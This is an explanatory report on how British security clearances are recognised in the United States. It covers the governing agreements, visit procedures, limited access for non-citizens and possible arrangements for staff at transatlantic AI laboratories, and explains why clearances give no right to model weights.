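The American order of June 2026 made no exception for people vetted by the British government. In other situations, American officials do give weight to a British clearance, though less than its holder might expect.

Recognition between the two countries means each government can confirm to the other that a person or site is cleared. The other government can rely on that confirmation when it decides whether to share classified material, so it doesn't have to repeat the checks. But a DeepMind engineer with Security Check (SC) clearance couldn't use her British clearance to get a job that requires an American one, even if British officials vouched for her in Washington.

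### The agreements behind recognition

The main basis for carrying clearances across is the General Security Agreement of 14 April 1961, with its Industrial Security Annex of 18 April 1984. A later UK–US cooperation agreement, published by the UK government, gives both dates and requires the two countries to follow these terms when storing, handling and exchanging classified material.

The 1961 agreement was still secret in March 2000, when the defence minister John Spellar told an MP it was "currently a classified document" (Hansard, *HC Deb 08 March 2000 vol 345 c708W*, 2000). He said both governments would have to agree to release it, and that they were discussing this.

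The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the American contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a fairly good idea of what US security agreements with other countries contain. Each government must give the other's classified information substantially the same protection as the other does. The agreements also limit how a government can use the information it receives and whether it can pass it to a third country.

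They don't commit either government to share anything or authorise anyone to release classified material. Britain could therefore meet every requirement and still have no right to see a particular American document.

Industrial security agreements set out what happens when one government's classified material goes to the other country's companies. The Netherlands has published an arrangement of this kind, the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), which puts into effect a 1960 agreement with the US and replaced an earlier set of procedures for industry. The British annex probably serves a similar purpose, though its details may differ.

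The clearest statement on individual employees is in a US diplomatic note on arms export rules, which the UK government has also published. In it, the United States accepts that employees with the right British clearance may see American classified defence articles, including technical data, in line with the 1961 agreement. An engineer in London with that clearance can therefore read an American SECRET report without an American clearance, as long as the US government has agreed to release it and she needs it for her work.

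#### How Washington would check a London site

Suppose an American defence firm wanted Google DeepMind to adapt a model in London using American SECRET reports. To find out whether DeepMind's office was cleared, the firm would have to ask the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, rather than asking DeepMind directly. DCSA would then ask the British government. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the firm must also have an export authorisation before it negotiates the contract, and must renew the check on the site every year.

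British rules would then govern how the London office protected the reports. The contract would require DeepMind to put the equivalent British marking on them and to get American consent before using them for anything else, such as training its next commercial model.

### Limited access for people who aren't American

If the engineer leaves London for a job with a cleared American company in California, she would instead come under the American system for contractors' employees, in which only US citizens can hold a clearance.

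This rule is stricter than the June order, which didn't apply to green card holders. Even with a green card, she couldn't get a clearance.

The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for one programme or project. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can grant it only in rare cases, when:

- the person has unique or unusual skills
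- a specific US government contract urgently needs those skills
- no American who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available

An AI researcher might meet the first condition more easily than most people, because few people know how to train a frontier model. The third condition would be harder to meet at a company with hundreds of American researchers.

The authorisation goes no higher than Secret and doesn't cover intelligence, nuclear weapons information, communications security, or anything the US government hasn't cleared for release to the person's own country. The exclusion of intelligence matters most for protecting a laboratory. If Anthropic moved a British security manager to San Francisco, this authorisation would not let him read American intelligence about the foreign intelligence services trying to recruit his colleagues.

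To apply, the company first needs either an official's written decision that the information can be disclosed or an export licence from the State Department. The senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the application, and the company must have an approved plan for controlling what the person can access. DCSA then requires a "Tier 5" investigation, normally used for Top Secret clearances, although the person can see nothing above Secret. A British clearance certificate can support the application but doesn't replace the investigation.

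The authorisation ends with the project. While it lasts, the American company can't post the engineer abroad to work on a classified programme. If Google wanted her to continue the same work at King's Cross, it would have to go through the British system.

### A visit to California

A visit is much easier to arrange than a job, but it still takes weeks. Suppose DeepMind has a British defence contract and a cleared site in London, and one of its engineers has SC clearance. She needs to discuss SECRET material with engineers at a cleared company in California.

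She first completes a request that gives the site, the subject and dates of the visit, her clearance, and a government or military contact. DeepMind's security officer checks that her clearance is valid for the whole visit, signs the form and sends it to the International Visits Control Office (IVCO), the Ministry of Defence office that handles these requests. IVCO completes its own part, which gives the Americans the British government's assurance, and forwards the request to the British Embassy in Washington.

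After that, IVCO receives no updates, so the engineer has to ask her American host how the request is going. The request must be in the Pentagon's visit system at least 30 working days before the visit. The Ministry of Defence says IVCO must receive it at least 35 working days (seven weeks) before the visit, to allow time for the embassy's work.

The American side can then do one of three things.

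| American response | Reason | What the engineer can discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the visit | Officials accept that she should see the information | Information up to the level and scope they set |
| Deny the request | Officials won't release the information | Only public information, if the host still wants to meet her |
| Decline to decide | The visit doesn't support a US government programme | Whatever the host's export authorisation covers, once Britain has confirmed her clearance |

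Even after an approval, the host company can refuse the visit. If it accepts, it must not tell the visitor how much officials have allowed her to see. She might therefore ask a reasonable technical question, get a vague answer, and be unable to tell whether the host was following the rules or didn't know the answer.

If no US defence contract is involved, the American company must already have an export licence, a technical assistance agreement (State Department permission to give foreigners technical help) or a similar approval. This would matter for a laboratory because much of its work with an American parent is unrelated to the Pentagon.

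Urgent visits have a faster route, but it still requires 14 days' notice. The Americans automatically reject later requests unless the visit supports a "mission critical" operation and a senior officer on the British defence staff in the US backs it. The Pentagon also stops processing ordinary visits around the New Year, so DeepMind would have to submit a request for an early January visit well before Christmas.

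#### What she can carry and disclose

The engineer's permission to hear American secrets doesn't allow her to share British ones. According to the Ministry of Defence, her security controller must brief her on the threats she may face and get the contracting authority's written approval for any British classified material she will disclose.

Her papers would normally travel through diplomatic channels. If she carried them herself, DeepMind would need approval and have to give five working days' notice. She couldn't leave them in a hotel safe. If her host handed her a SECRET report, she could accept it only if she could take it to a British embassy or consulate the same day. Otherwise the host would have to send it through government channels.

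### How this fits a transatlantic AI company

Researchers at a laboratory with offices in London and California can change the same code on the same day, discuss the results on a video call, and fly out the following week if the call doesn't settle things. If they had to wait 35 working days for a visit, a team that updated its code every working day would produce 35 versions in that time.

Most of this work isn't classified, so the visit procedure doesn't apply to it. The engineer could fly to California tomorrow to discuss Gemini's ordinary training code, if Google and American export rules allowed it. The delay would become a serious problem only if a government classified part of the laboratory's main research, or if the company adopted similar rules for its own secrets.

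For a small classified project, one recurring request can cover any number of visits over 12 months, though only to the named sites and on the named subject. DeepMind could add colleagues to the request later. If the host is part of a larger group, an American approval can also cover visits to its other divisions and subsidiaries, as long as the purpose and the information stay the same.

Daily calls remain difficult under these provisions, because a classified video call would need a secure system and a communications plan approved by the security authorities. Long assignments are also difficult, because a foreign engineer can join a cleared American contractor for an extended period only if a contract or government agreement makes it essential.

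Dividing the work would probably be simpler. A small team in London could adapt a model with British SECRET reports while a cleared American team did the equivalent work in California, and both could use the company's shared unclassified tools. The teams would then need only a few classified meetings a year. They would lose some of the benefit of working together, especially if one team found a problem in the classified data that it couldn't explain on an ordinary call.

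### What a special arrangement for AI staff could contain

The two countries have made special arrangements for sensitive technology before. The US–UK Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty created an "approved community" of organisations that could exchange certain defence items under an American export exemption. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2014) lists the British members as government sites, cleared officials who need the information, and companies that both governments have accepted, along with their employees. The 2020 edition requires a company to meet the background-check standard for List X and provides for ministry officials to visit and check compliance.

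The treaty would be a poor model for everyday AI research. According to the U.S. State Department's *How does the UK exemption work?*, both governments choose which projects qualify, and the exemption doesn't cover commercial sales. The newer AUKUS export exemptions let approved organisations in Britain, Australia and the US exchange many defence items without individual American licences but, like the treaty, don't turn a British clearance into an American one.

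The US and Britain have had a Mutual Defense Agreement on nuclear weapons since 1958 and have amended it ten times, which shows that a pact on one technology can last. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-UK Mutual Defense Agreement fact sheet* (2024), the latest amendment clarifies which levels and types of information they can exchange and removes a ten-year limit on the provision for physical transfers. The two governments control the nuclear secrets they exchange, but an AI agreement would have to cover models that belong to companies, which might not want either government to decide who can work on them.

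An arrangement for AI staff could contain:

- a list of company employees in each country whom both governments had agreed to trust
- standing permission for those employees to visit named offices, so that they didn't need a new request for each trip
- an export licence, agreed in advance, that let them keep working on named models during an emergency order
- an approved system for classified calls
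- a named person in each country who could receive urgent warnings about spies

The export licence would probably be the most valuable item, because an emergency order could affect far more people than classified visits do. In June Washington eventually exempted Anthropic's foreign employees because they worked for the company, and did not require them to hold clearances. An arrangement based on employment and the company's own access controls might therefore be quicker to agree than one based on vetting. It would also avoid excluding French or Indian researchers in London who hadn't lived in Britain long enough for a full check.

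American officials would have good reason to be cautious. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of trusted staff to choose whom to approach, and Washington would rely on a company in another country to report when somebody left or came under pressure. Britain could offer to inspect the company's controls, but it would need new powers or the company's consent.

The two governments have made public commitments on AI that come close to recognising the clearances of company staff, but both are about government testers. Their technology agreement promises staff exchanges between AISI and CAISI, and Britain's October announcement concerned AISI's access to American models.

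### Why a clearance gives no right to the weights

Recognition of clearances applies to classified information. Under the American contractor rules, information is classified only if officials have decided that it needs protection for national security and designated it as classified. Britain's published agreement with Luxembourg, the *Agreement Concerning the Protection of Classified Information* (2016), also covers classified information that the two governments, or companies in their countries, produce or exchange.

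A commercial model's weights normally aren't classified, so these agreements don't cover them. Even if the British government has confirmed the engineer's SC clearance to the US government, Google can still refuse to let her copy Gemini's weights.

The position would be different for a separate copy of the model that the Pentagon had paid a laboratory to train on SECRET reports. If officials classified that copy and the US government agreed to release it, it could be sent through government channels to a cleared site in London, where engineers with SC clearance could work on it.

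Recognition of British clearances could still help a laboratory protect its commercial weights. If the US government shared a SECRET warning about a spy at King's Cross, a security manager there with a British clearance could read it without an American one.
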